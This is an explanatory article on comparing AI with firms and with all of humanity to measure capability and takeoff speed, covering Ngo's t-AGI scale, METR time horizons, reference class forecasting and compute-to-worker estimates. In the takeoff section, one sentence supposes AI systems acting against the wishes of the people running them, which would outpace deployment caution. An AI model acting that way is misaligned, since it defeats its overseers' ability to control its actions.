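# Comparing AI with firms and with human civilisation to measure capability and takeoff speed

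## What is being compared, and for what purpose

People who forecast artificial intelligence often describe a future system by the humans it would match, such as a single expert, a large company, a country or everyone alive. This is convenient because there is no agreed scale for machine ability and most readers have some idea of what a large company can do. But it also hides big differences in meaning. Sam Altman and two other OpenAI leaders wrote in *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) that within ten years AI systems could conceivably carry out as much productive activity as one of today's largest corporations. The AI researcher Richard Ngo writes in *Clarifying and predicting AGI* that he usually thinks of superintelligence as a system that could beat all 8 billion people working together on a task for a year.

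The comparison with a corporation is mostly about volume of work. Someone could roughly check it by adding up the work AI systems do in a year and comparing the total with the output of a very large retailer or carmaker. Enough copies of a competent but unremarkable system might match that output. The comparison with 8 billion people is about difficulty, and copies of an unremarkable system would not meet it unless together they could solve problems that humanity as a whole cannot. Nobody can test this directly because 8 billion people have never worked together on one task, so anyone who applies the standard has to guess how well they would do.

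Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that can do nearly all the cognitive tasks a human can. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all of those tasks. Stricter definitions, such as Ngo's, require it to far exceed all humans working together, while OpenAI's looser wording is "dramatically more capable than even AGI". Two people who both predict superintelligence by 2035 may therefore be predicting very different levels of capability.

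### People, output, money and winning

A comparison between AI and a human group can measure at least four things: number of people, output, money, or the ability to win a contest. These measures can give very different results, as the example of an imaginary translation service shows.

Suppose a human translator translates 2,000 words a day at 10 cents a word, and the AI service translates 2 billion words a day at a hundredth of a cent a word. It would take a million human translators to match the service's volume, but its revenue is $200,000 a day, which is what a thousand of them would earn. Its output is 2 billion translated words a day, though many of them will be in chat messages and web pages that nobody would have paid a human to translate. The service would also lose to a fifty-person translation agency in a competition for a government contract, because it cannot find the client,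 negotiate terms or take responsibility for its mistakes.

All of these are true of the same system on the same day, and the first two differ by a factor of a thousand. "As much productive activity as a large corporation" most naturally refers to output, but a reader could take it to mean staff or revenue. Ngo's standard is about winning, which revenue figures would do little to test.

### Three uses of a comparison

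Forecasters use these comparisons for three purposes. This division is meant to help in reading the literature, and forecasters do not usually draw it themselves.

One use of these comparisons is to provide a unit of size. "The AI systems at this bank do the work of 3,000 clerks" describes how much the systems do, without predicting what will happen next.

A comparison can also serve as a precedent, when somebody reasons from what happened to firms or countries to what will happen with AI. In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, Zach Freitas-Groff asks what share of the world's resources superhuman AI might come to control. One of his guides is the share that governments and corporations control now, which ranges from 4.7% to 50% across his measures, with a weighted average of 20%. He uses this comparison because he considers an organised group of people in some sense superintelligent compared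 with any one member. He calls the whole exercise rough, and notes that superhuman AI might be more or less capable than an organisation and that it is hard to say which resources belong to a collective and which to the individuals in it.

In the third use, the human group is a rival. The aim is to judge, for example, whether a software company that runs on AI systems could drive its human-staffed competitors out of business, or whether a country with the best AI could outgrow all the others. For this purpose, the size of the AI workforce matters only so far as it helps the company or country win.

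A comparison may work well for measuring AI's capability but badly for predicting takeoff speed. Suppose a developer's AI systems do the work of a 50,000-person firm. The headcount is then a fair unit of size, but it does not follow that AI will grow as firms have grown. A firm that wants to grow from 50,000 staff to 500,000 has to hire, train and manage them, which normally takes many years. *Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group guide to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), summarises him as saying that organisations are hard to improve even with vast effort, whereas a developer might scale up an AI project by orders of magnitude just by buying more hardware. The guide's discussion also contains a good objection to the claim about hardware. If hardware is cheap and helpful, developers will probably have bought plenty of it before their systems reach human level,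 so less of the easy growth will be left. Resolving this disagreement requires facts about hardware and AI development, and the history of hiring at large firms is of little help.

Even as a unit of size, the firm works only over certain timescales. *Superintelligence 5*, from the same reading group, gives the example of somebody trying to take a packet of chewing gum from the retailer Target. The employee on the spot reacts about as fast as a person guarding their own gum, and the company adds no extra thinking in that moment. Its managers did their thinking earlier, perhaps over months or years, when they worked out the procedures and incentives that put the employee there. "As capable as Target" is therefore a meaningful description of performance on a year-long project, but it means very little for a problem that has to be solved in five seconds.

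The data centres that AI developers need are building projects, so the record of past building projects is a sensible guide to when a new data centre will open. It is no guide to what the AI systems inside will be able to do.

### Forecasting from past cases

Most of the method for using a precedent well comes from research on planning. Suppose a town wants to know when its new library will open. The architect adds up the stages of the plan and gets 24 months. This is an inside view, a forecast based on the details of the case itself. A second forecaster instead finds 40 libraries of similar size that other towns also planned to finish in 24 months. Eight of them opened on time, the median took 30 months, and four took more than 48. The 40 libraries are a reference class, a set of past or existing cases to which the forecaster assigns the new one. The share that opened on time, 20%, is a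 base rate. The second forecaster predicts that the new library will probably take about 30 months, with a one in ten chance of taking more than 48. This is an outside view, a forecast based on the record of the reference class.

*From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (2013) describes reference class forecasting as placing a project within a statistical distribution of outcomes, without trying to predict particular events. The second forecaster therefore does not try to predict a late steel delivery or a flooded basement.

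The psychologist Daniel Kahneman and the business scholar Dan Lovallo made the best-known case for the outside view in *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* (1993). They argued that decision makers strongly tend to treat each problem as unique. Decision makers anchor their predictions on plans and scenarios, neglect the statistics of the past, and end up too optimistic. In a passage that Freitas-Groff quotes, Kahneman and Lovallo say the outside view is obviously much more likely to be realistic than predicting from plans and scenarios, when people apply both methods with equal skill.

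In *Beware the 'inside view'*, Kahneman describes how he learned this himself. In the 1970s he led a team in Israel writing a school textbook on judgment and decision making. After about a year he asked everyone to write down how long the rest would take, and the answers clustered around two years. Then he asked Seymour Fox, the team's expert on curriculum development, how similar teams had fared. Fox said that about 40% had never finished and that the others had taken seven to ten years. He rated the present team slightly below average. The book took eight more years. Fox had already known the other teams' history when he wrote down his own estimate, which was in line with everyone else's.

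Kahneman calls the accuracy of Fox's figures a fluke and does not count it as evidence. He argues more generally that a big project can go wrong in many ways, most of them too improbable to plan for, yet the chance that at least one will happen is high. The outcomes of past projects already reflect the divorces, illnesses and quarrels with officials that no plan lists.

There is a fair amount of evidence that people plan too optimistically. *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* (Flyvbjerg, Garbuio and Lovallo, 2009) describes experiments in which psychology students predicted when they would finish their honours theses. About 70% took longer than their own "realistic" estimate, and the average student took 55 days, 22 more than predicted. In construction the errors can be much larger. The Sydney Opera House opened in 1973, ten years late, and cost 102 million Australian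 dollars against a first budget of 7 million. But politicians had deliberately set that budget low to get the project approved before an election, so the overrun is poor evidence of honest optimism. It is reasonable to suspect that a company would similarly skew forecasts of its own products' abilities, up or down, to suit its interests.

Cantarelli, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *Reference class forecasting*, reviewed 61 articles on this outside-view method and found positive results overall, with some conditions. For 420 public buildings in Turkey, reference classes improved cost forecasts, most clearly before the design stage, but other statistical methods did better once detailed designs existed. A researcher studying Icelandic transport projects found no clear reason to switch to the method, because existing forecasts were already fairly accurate. Batselier and Vanhoucke, whose work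 the review covers, found that the method beat its competitors only when the past projects were similar enough to the new one. A broad class such as "road projects" includes many cases that vary widely, while a narrow class fits better but may hold too few cases to be reliable.

No finished case of AGI exists, so the outside view, which forecasts from the outcomes of similar past projects, has no direct cases to use. *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* concedes that the outside view may miss extreme outcomes with no historical precedent, and treats these as a rare exception. They probably are rare in railway planning, but much of the argument about AI concerns outcomes of this kind.

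Novelty does not always rule out a reference class, though. An article in McKinsey Quarterly discusses EMI, the company where Godfrey Hounsfield developed the CT scanner. EMI had little experience of selling medical equipment, but its managers bet heavily on the scanner and tried to build everything in house. Competitors with established sales networks overtook it, and EMI lost money and left the market. The scanner was new, but other companies had already taken new products into unfamiliar markets, and according to the article EMI could have learned from them. This is weak evidence, because it is a single case picked with hindsight. Still, it suggests that forecasters should decide which question about AI they want to answer before they call AI unprecedented. They disagree considerably about which reference classes fit.

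### Timelines and takeoff

Timelines and takeoff speed are two of the main forecasts people make with these comparisons. A timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach some milestone, usually AGI. Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it, and a shorter period means a faster takeoff. Timelines and takeoff speed can vary separately. One person might expect AGI in 2060 and superintelligence a week later, while another might expect AGI in 2030 and then thirty years of gradual improvement.

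*Superintelligence 6* describes Bostrom's three speeds of takeoff. A slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. The speed matters because it limits what people could do in response. Legislators could pass and amend laws during a slow takeoff, but would not have time to meet during a fast one.

Other writers use the same words for different lengths of time. For Owen Cotton-Barratt and Toby Ord, a fast takeoff might take months, weeks or days, and a slow one years or decades. Takeoffs of six months and three years are both moderate by Bostrom's categories, but Cotton-Barratt and Ord would call the first fast and the second slow. It therefore helps to ask people who expect a "slow takeoff" how long they think it will take.

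The length of a takeoff also depends on its endpoint, which can be defined by comparison with humans. A forecaster who ends the takeoff when AI clearly surpasses the best individual experts will report a shorter one than a forecaster who waits until a system can beat 8 billion people working together, even if both expect the same progress each year. Cotton-Barratt and Ord offer two endpoints: AI that far exceeds human capacities in almost all areas, or a world in which AI does almost all economically productive work.

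Capability takeoff is the growth of what AI can do, and impact takeoff is the growth of its effects on the world. Suppose a developer finishes a system that could do a fifth of all office work. AI capability has grown as soon as the system is finished, but its impact grows only as offices hand the work over, which may take years because managers have to reorganise, employees may resist and regulators may want to see trials first. Impact can also grow faster than capability. A developer might keep its best systems for its own research and then release them all at once, or AI systems might act against the wishes of the people running them, in which case caution about deployment would not slow them down.

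A comparison can track takeoff in capability or in impact, depending on what it counts. Revenue and delivered output track impact, so they will lag behind capability if companies are slow to adopt AI. The ability to win a contest is closer to capability, though a system may have it for some time before anyone finds out. A headcount can track either, since "AI equal to a million workers" may mean that AI has taken on a million workers' worth of tasks or that it could if asked.

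## Comparing AI with people who work for a fixed time, alone or in groups

What people can do depends on how long they have to work, as well as on how many of them there are. A lawyer can name a statute in a second and draft a simple contract in a day, but may need a month to prepare a large case. In *Clarifying and predicting AGI*, Richard Ngo uses working time to define a scale for AI. A system is a t-AGI if it outperforms most human experts at most kinds of cognitive work when the experts have time t for each task. His examples run from one second to one year. He prefers a scale because a yes-or-no threshold for AGI becomes less useful as AI gets close to it.

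| Time t | Tasks on which the system must beat most experts |
|---|---|
| 1 second | Answering trivia questions, recognising objects in pictures, judging whether a sentence is grammatical |
| 1 minute | Answering questions about a short text or video, looking up a fact, justifying an opinion |
| 1 hour | Sitting an exam, writing a short article, diagnosing a patient, giving a legal opinion |
| 1 day | Negotiating a business deal, developing a new app, reviewing a scientific paper |
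| 1 month | Founding a startup, supervising a large project, writing an operating system, making a scientific discovery |
| 1 year | Nearly everything |

The scale stops at a year because Ngo thinks people can almost always break up longer projects, such as the proof of Fermat's last theorem, into parts that don't require the full context.

Ngo expects AI to master short tasks before long ones. Staying coherent over a long task is hard even for humans, and a language model gets further from the situations in its training data as the task goes on. Training on long tasks also takes more computing power and calendar time, so developers can gather less data. In early 2023 he judged that existing systems were 1-second AGIs, close to being 1-minute AGIs, and a couple of years away from being 1-hour AGIs.

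### What the definition leaves open

Ngo confirmed in the comments that the time limit applies only to people, and that the AI can take any amount of time. A system that takes a week to solve a problem that experts solve in an hour could therefore still be a 1-hour AGI. He also disregards how many copies of the system run at once. He suggests that a principled limit might be some fraction of the world's computing power, but expects that a system able to do a task at all will almost always need a negligible share of it.

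Ngo doubts that it matters much which experts the system is compared with, but they do need to be experts, because most laypeople have so little experience of most tasks that beating them at chess or programming means little. A reader asked whether the system would have to reach the 50th or the 99th percentile. Read literally, "most" means just over half of the experts on just over half of the tasks.

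The choice of tasks is a bigger problem. Suppose a system beats most experts at programming and summarising even when they have a day, at diagnosis when they have an hour, and at negotiation and event planning only when they have a minute. It wins on three of the five kinds of task at one hour, so it is a 1-hour AGI. But if we split programming into web programming, data analysis and game programming, the same system wins on four of seven kinds at one day, so it is a 1-day AGI. One reader suggested fixing a procedure for sampling tasks, which would at least stop people from choosing tasks to get the result they want.

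### Adding more people

Ngo expects the first 100t-AGIs to be far better than any human on tasks that take only time t. To describe performance at that level, he defines a (t,n)-AGI as one that beats any group of n people working together on a task for time t. His standard for superintelligence is then a (1 year, 8 billion)-AGI. Even a (t,1)-AGI has to beat the best person alive, while a t-AGI only has to beat most experts.

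Extra people help much more with some tasks than with others. Suppose a law firm has 1,000 documents and each takes an hour to check. One person needs 1,000 hours, while 1,000 people need one hour. To match the group over an hour, AI must check 1,000 documents instead of one. A developer could do this by running 1,000 copies of a system that checks one document well. Matching the larger n therefore takes more computing power, which Ngo's definition leaves out, but no new ability.

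By contrast, suppose a long proof has 50 steps, each of which takes a day and cannot begin until the previous one is complete. The proof would take 50 days whether one competent mathematician worked on it or 1,000 did. Neither the individual nor the group could finish in 30 days, so over that period the group is no harder for an AI to beat than the individual.

Real proofs are less rigid than this, because nobody knows the steps in advance and mathematicians can search for them separately. If each of 100 mathematicians has an independent 1% chance of finding the key idea in a year, there is a 63% chance that at least one will find it. With 1,000 mathematicians, it is almost certain. The actual gain would be smaller, since people with similar training tend to try similar ideas. Still, a large group has an advantage during the search, though it loses most of it once somebody finds the idea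 and has to work through the argument.

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests AI systems, makes the same distinction between divisible and indivisible work. Its page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that 1,000 separate one-hour maths problems do not make a 1,000-hour task, because many people could easily divide them up. METR's typical long task is debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals new problems that only someone who knows what has already failed can understand.

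Ngo does not specify how the n people organise themselves, and this matters even for simple work. If the 1,000 document checkers each pick one of 1,000 files at random, they will check only about 632 different files. A manager with a list would fix this, but nobody knows what the equivalent would be for 8 billion people. How much a given number of AI "workers" can do also depends on how much each extra worker adds.

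### Knowledge the expert already has

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, objected to when Ngo starts timing the human. The physicist Edward Witten can answer many questions about string theory in one second, but only because he has spent many years building up intuitions. Byrnes suggested that the human should start the task knowing only what appears several times on the internet. He also gave an example from his work on a new kind of lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light. After puzzling over the design for a month or two, he could immediately list the effects of using a less powerful laser, even if nobody had raised the question before. Byrnes thought the important ability was what he had been doing in those months, which the quick answer merely drew on.

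Ngo replied that his framework already covers this. He counts a month of original lidar research as a one-month task, so he would expect it to need a 1-month AGI. He argued that it is unfair to ask an AI only about the details that one expert has been studying, because GPT-4 would probably know things about lidar in general that the expert does not. Byrnes then proposed letting Witten choose the question himself, since scientists choose which areas to explore. Ngo answered that an AI could equally pose a question that no human could answer in a second.

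Counting the learning time deals with Witten's quick answers, but it does not settle whether tasks of the same length are similarly hard for AI. Byrnes thought that AI might soon summarise a 10,000-page book, which takes a person about a month, but that language models would not be able to do a month of original lidar research without new algorithms. Ngo agreed that AI would not become able to do all one-month tasks at once, but expected the gaps between them to be shorter than people would otherwise think. If Byrnes is right, knowing a system's t does not help much to predict which jobs it can do.

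Another reader challenged the claim that a 1-year AGI could do nearly everything, because becoming a surgeon or learning higher mathematics from scratch takes longer than a year. An AI that could do every existing profession but not learn new ones would still leave work for humans as new professions appeared. The same surgeon has to learn both anatomy and how to operate, so Ngo could not answer the objection by dividing the training into shorter courses for different people. The objection seems correct, though it only shows that the scale should go beyond a year.

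### METR's time horizon

METR's time horizon is the main measure for comparing AI with one person working for a limited time. It is the time skilled people need for tasks that a model completes with a stated probability, usually 50%. The tasks come from two collections, RE-Bench and HCAST, and from a set of 66 shorter tasks that METR introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). They are mostly software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity problems that a computer can score.

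METR pays professionals, who have about five years' experience on average, to do most of its tasks as quickly as they can. It takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts, so a task that took one person an hour and another four hours counts as a two-hour task. METR compares these people to new hires or freelancers, who lack the background knowledge of somebody already working on a project.

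AI agents then attempt the same tasks, usually six times each. METR fits a logistic curve, which falls from nearly certain success on short tasks to nearly certain failure on long ones. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* specifies that the curve uses the logarithm of human time. It can be written as

P = 1 / (1 + (T/h)^β)

where P is the probability of success, T is the time a human needs, h is the 50% time horizon and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When T equals h, P is 50%.

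The length of task that OpenAI's GPT-5 can complete depends heavily on the required reliability. In *tdko's Shortform*, the forum user tdo (2025) gives METR's first estimates of its time horizon as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% reliability and 25 minutes at 80%. The 25-minute figure is the relevant one for an employer who needs work to be right four times out of five. Together, the two estimates imply a β of about 0.8, and on that curve GPT-5 would succeed at 89% of ten-minute tasks and roughly a quarter of eight-hour tasks.

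A 50% success rate can be an average over tasks that a model always completes and tasks that it always fails. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. The 80% figure is also not fully separate from the 50% figure. METR (2026) notes that the curve has only two parameters, so a model that gets better at very hard tasks can end up with a lower 80% horizon.

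The 50% horizon has risen very quickly. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives most of the values below. The figure for Claude Opus 4.5 comes from episode 47 of the podcast AXRP (2026), and the one for Claude Mythos Preview comes from *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* in Faster, Please!

| Model | Period | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
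| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | About 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Late 2025 | 4 hours 50 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | Spring 2026 | Roughly 16 hours |

The values for GPT-5 differ because METR has since revised its method. When METR (2026) moved to a larger set of tasks in January, its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55% and its estimate for Opus 4.5 by 11%. Its estimate of the doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89. Ngo guessed in 2023 that t would grow tenfold every 18 months, or double every five and a half months. Horizons on METR's tasks have grown faster than that, but these tasks cover a small part of "most cognitive tasks", and METR expects horizons across all economically valuable work to vary by several orders of magnitude.

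### Where the measurement runs out

When METR added Mythos Preview in May 2026, it noted on the chart that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Finding the 50% point requires tasks that the model fails as well as tasks that it passes. According to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), most of the tasks behind the original calculation took people eight hours or less. A few were longer. For example, experts took an average of 23 hours 37 minutes to write the payment-processing code that Marcus describes in *The latest AI scaling graph*. Once a model passes most of the long tasks, the 50% point depends on very few results.

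This was already a problem for Opus 4.6, whose confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours. Lee quotes METR's David Rein calling the measurement "extremely noisy". *How to game the METR plot* counts only 14 tasks in the range that mattered most for an earlier group of models, so one or two extra successes could raise a score significantly.

Multiplying the time a task takes people by a given factor doesn't always make it harder for AI by the same amount. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks, using a more flexible curve. Difficulty for AI hardly rose between tasks that take people 2 minutes and tasks that take 30, then climbed steadily. Going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was therefore much easier than going from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks, though both are tenfold increases. Forecasters who extend a straight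 line from the short tasks may misjudge how quickly AI will progress on the long ones.

In November 2026, METR published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, describes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Some abilities were still improving exponentially. But when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful, and the models were also worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments. These results fit Byrnes's view that the kind of work matters as well as its length.

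Data from inside AI companies support the same conclusion. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calculates that AI succeeds 80% of the time on real tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure includes an upward adjustment for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools. On METR's chart, Mythos Preview has an 80% horizon of about four hours. Part of the gap arises because an expert who knows the project may finish a task up to ten times faster than METR's contractors, so the same task counts as shorter when the expert's time is used. Researchers also choose which tasks to give AI, so those tasks are not a representative sample of their work. Even so, the gap is large enough that a four-hour horizon does not mean AI can do half a day of an experienced employee's work.

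### Ngo's forecasts for the end of 2025

Ngo also listed forecasts in early 2023 that he thought were each more likely than not to come true by the end of 2025. He mostly expected the advances within two years, but allowed 2.75 years because other people might judge them by different standards. The evidence on a few of the forecasts is fairly good.

He predicted that AI would design, code and distribute whole apps by itself, except the most complex ones. 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* reports Anthropic's claim in late 2025 that Claude could work alone for more than 30 hours and build an entire app like the workplace chat program Slack. This supports the design and coding parts of his prediction, but it is a company's account of its own product and does not show that Claude distributed the app.

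Ngo's forecast that AI would beat any human on any computer task that a typical office worker can do in ten minutes looks too strong. GPT-5's curve implies that it fails about one in ten software tasks of that length, even though software is a strong area for AI. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), METR wrote that AI agents could not reliably handle even fairly low-skill computer work such as remote executive assistance. The paper came out nine months before the forecast's deadline, but the forecast covers every human and every such task, so a single exception would make it wrong.

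He expected the best humans to remain better at robustly pursuing a plan over several days, and he was probably right. Opus 4.5, one of the strongest models at the end of 2025, had a 50% time horizon of less than five hours. Claude's 30-hour session does not contradict this, because a time horizon measures how long a task would take a person, and an AI can run for 30 hours on a task that a person would finish sooner.

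Most of the other forecasts remain unscored. They include predictions that AI would do better than most peer reviewers, write publishable books and make coherent five-minute films, and that 5% of American adults would report repeated romantic or sexual interactions with a chatbot. Settling them would take blind comparisons or surveys from that time.

### Tests against groups

METR's time horizon measures t and not n. It rates AI by how long one expert needs for the same tasks, and Witkin's *Against the METR graph* quotes METR's statement that "None of our tasks involve interacting with other autonomous agents". A model with a 16-hour horizon has roughly matched one contractor over two working days, on tasks where it succeeds half the time. The chart doesn't show how the model would compare with eight contractors given the same two days.

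Another METR experiment comes closer to comparing AI with a group. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes how METR used the NanoGPT speedrun, a public project in which volunteers compete to train a small language model as fast as possible. Since May 2024, volunteers have cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two minutes, a 33-fold speedup over 82 recorded improvements. METR estimated that each 1% speedup took about 16 hours of human work, or roughly $2,500. It then gave six AI models up to $10,000 per run to make further improvements, and estimated the budget at which AI and human work would produce the same gain. Its estimates of this "expenditure horizon" ranged from zero to $3,300. GPT-5 made no real progress, while the newer GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 achieved speedups of about 1% and 1.5%.

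At METR's rate, which it calls very uncertain, the gain from Opus 4.8 was equivalent to about 24 hours of a volunteer's work. The community's whole 33-fold speedup would be equivalent to around 5,600 hours, or nearly three years of full-time work by one person. But these figures still only compare the labour each gain would take, and the models did not compete against the volunteer team. They started from the 78th record, when the easiest improvements were probably gone, but they could build on everything the volunteers had worked out. A direct contest would start both sides from the original 45-minute program and give them the same number of weeks, though newer models may have seen the volunteers' published solutions in training.

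## Converting computing power into a number of workers

Forecasters who compare AI with a workforce of thousands or millions usually get the number by division:

N = C / c

The number of worker-equivalents is N = C/c, where C is the computing power available to run AI systems and c is the computing power needed to match one human worker on the tasks that AI can do. If a company's chips perform 10^24 operations a day, and matching one worker for a day takes 10^18 operations, the company can run a million worker-equivalents.

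Forecasters often estimate the number of workers by dividing the number of tokens a company's chips can process in a day by the number equivalent to one person's day of work. Tokens are the words and pieces of words that a language model reads and writes, and one token is about three-quarters of an English word.

Tom Davidson, a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, made an early estimate of how many copies of GPT-4 OpenAI could run at once. He assumed that OpenAI could use the same chips that had trained the model. Training took roughly 3 × 10^25 operations over 115 days, so the chips could do about 3 × 10^18 operations a second. He estimated that GPT-4 needed 10^12 operations for each token, which gives 3 million tokens a second. At 10 tokens a second per copy, that is enough for 300,000 copies.

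These copies would work 24 hours a day. A person thinking at the same pace for eight hours a day would process a third as many tokens, so the 300,000 copies would match 900,000 such people. Only some published counts make this adjustment.

Other forecasters gave much larger estimates for systems that did not exist yet. Holden Karnofsky argued in 2022 that the computing power used to train the first human-level AI could run several hundred million copies of it for about a year each. In 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, suggested perhaps 100 million human-equivalents.

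### Epoch AI's estimate for OpenAI

In October 2025 Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated how many "digital workers" OpenAI had the hardware to run. It began with the number of tokens GPT-5 could generate in a day, which it calculated both from hardware and from usage.

For the hardware calculation, Epoch estimated that OpenAI had the equivalent of 1.1 million Nvidia H100 chips. It assumed that about 44% of this capacity ran finished models and the rest went to training and experiments. Chips running a model usually work far below their top speed, so Epoch adjusted for this and got about 10^25 operations a day. GPT-5 probably needed 100 to 600 billion operations per token, so OpenAI could generate roughly 10 to 100 trillion tokens a day.

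For the usage calculation, Epoch estimated that ChatGPT sent 4 billion messages a day at 4,000 tokens each, or 16 trillion tokens. Epoch added 25% for developers who build GPT-5 into their own software, for a total of 20 trillion. It then combined the two calculations into a median of 19 trillion tokens a day. Epoch thought this figure was about the right size because Google's models reportedly processed 980 trillion tokens in July 2025, or more than 30 trillion a day.

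Epoch then estimated how many tokens make up a human workday. People think far more words than they say or write, so Epoch used a thinking speed of 380 words a minute. Over eight hours this comes to about 182,000 words, or 240,000 tokens. Dividing 19 trillion tokens by 240,000 gives about 80 million workers.

That calculation treats a GPT-5 token as equivalent to a token of human thought. Epoch therefore also tried a conversion based on METR's software tasks. GPT-5 typically used 100,000 to 1 million tokens on a task that takes a person an hour, or 0.8 to 8 million tokens for an eight-hour day. At that rate, 19 trillion tokens match a day's work by only 2.4 to 24 million people.

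Epoch combined these conversions into a median estimate of 7 million workers, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to around 300 million. The median is more than three times the 2.1 million staff of the world's largest employer. But the interval runs from a fifth of that employer's staff to close to the population of the United States, so the median should be quoted with it.

Part of this uncertainty would remain even if OpenAI published all its data. Epoch notes that GPT-5 translates text with far fewer tokens than the thinking-speed measure implies for a person. The same chips can therefore run many more AI translators than AI programmers, so the number of workers depends on which jobs we count.

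Token totals can also overstate how much work AI does, because agents (AI systems that carry out tasks over many steps) reread their earlier steps. According to Tom's Hardware's *AI agents use 5x more tokens than humans as cached prompts explode*, more than 85% of agents' tokens on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, come from text the model has already processed. If 85% of tokens are rereading, a forecaster who counts every token as new work will overestimate the number of workers by a factor of nearly seven.

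### Counting brains instead of tokens

Some earlier estimates divided computing power by that of a human brain. If a brain does 10^15 operations a second, it does 8.64 × 10^19 in a day, and OpenAI's 10^25 daily operations would match about 116,000 brains.

Epoch rounds this to 100,000 and calls it around 500 times smaller than its own estimate. The factor of 500 appears to be a mistake, because Epoch's median of 7 million is about 60 times larger than 116,000, and the estimate of 80 million from thinking speed is nearly 700 times larger.

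The two methods also differ in the length of the working day, which is 24 hours in the brain calculation and eight in the token calculation. If we count eight hours of brain activity as a day's work, OpenAI's chips match about 350,000 workers, and the gap with Epoch's median falls to a factor of 20.

Nobody knows precisely how many operations a brain performs. If the figure is 10^14 a second rather than 10^15, the number of workers is ten times higher. AI also may not need as many operations as a brain to do the same job. In Epoch's 80-million estimate, each worker-equivalent uses about 1.25 × 10^17 operations a day, less than 1% of what a brain would do in eight hours at 10^15 a second. For an existing model, it makes more sense to measure the computing power it uses on a task, though the brain method might still help with a future system that nobody can measure yet.

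### More recent counts

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI chip users explorer* estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew from 386,000 H100-equivalents in 2024 to 1.7 million in 2025. If we replace 1.1 million with 1.7 million in the October 2025 calculation and change nothing else, the median rises from 7 million workers to about 11 million.

Epoch's *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, October 2026) gives a broader estimate, covering chips for the whole industry. The supply of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory built into AI chips, limits how many chips manufacturers can make. Li and Bye therefore calculated how many chips equivalent to Nvidia's GB300 could be made with the memory projected to ship from 2025 through 2027, then multiplied by the number of agents each chip could run at once. They count an agent as one continuously running session of a model like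 those behind Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex.

Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* estimates that 33 to 171 million agents were running on the most capable models. An agent that never stops works 168 hours a week, 4.2 times as long as someone with a 40-hour job. Li and Bye therefore equate these agents with about 140 to 700 million full-time employees, counting only hours worked. By comparison, the United States has around 100 million knowledge workers.

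The choice of model makes an even bigger difference. The same chips could run about 1.9 billion agents on DeepSeek V4 Pro, a cheaper model. That is 11 to 58 times as many as on the most capable models, but each agent could presumably do less. Together, the 1.9 billion agents would work as many hours as 8 billion full-time employees.

The two estimates measure different things, so they don't show that the AI workforce grew from 7 million to hundreds of millions in a year. The earlier estimate converts tokens into workers and covers one company's existing chips, while the later one converts hours and covers chips for every company, including many that manufacturers have yet to ship. The difference in coverage alone is large, since Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together had about 20% to 30% of the world's AI computing power at the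 end of 2025. Li and Bye add that delays in building data centres could hold up the use of new chips.

Counting operations has also become a poorer way to estimate how many agents a set of chips can run. An agent needs quick access to everything it has read, so memory matters as well as raw speed. Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, found that the capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold while 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. The calculation assumes an agent with 262,000 tokens already in memory and about 1,000 new ones per request, according to *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026). When Epoch tested the GB300 running Kimi K3, it got about half the predicted throughput. An error of that size could halve an estimate of the number of agents, but it is small compared with the 750-fold range of Epoch's 2025 interval.

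How fast the number of AI workers grows depends partly on whether their ability stays the same. Emberson reports in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that world AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. If each worker always needed the same computing power, the number of workers could grow at that rate. But Epoch AI reports that the cost of a given level of performance has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023, so a company with a fixed budget could run about 13 times as many workers of the same ability each year. In practice, companies use some of the savings to run more capable models instead.

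There may not be enough paying customers for all these agents. Li and Bye calculate that if just 20% of the computing power earned money at current prices, it would bring in $2.6 to $5.3 trillion a year. Leading developers' revenues would reach only about $1 trillion by the end of 2027, even if they kept growing fivefold annually. Prices will probably keep falling, which would lower Li and Bye's estimate, but some of the agents could still sit idle.

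### Work that AI cannot do

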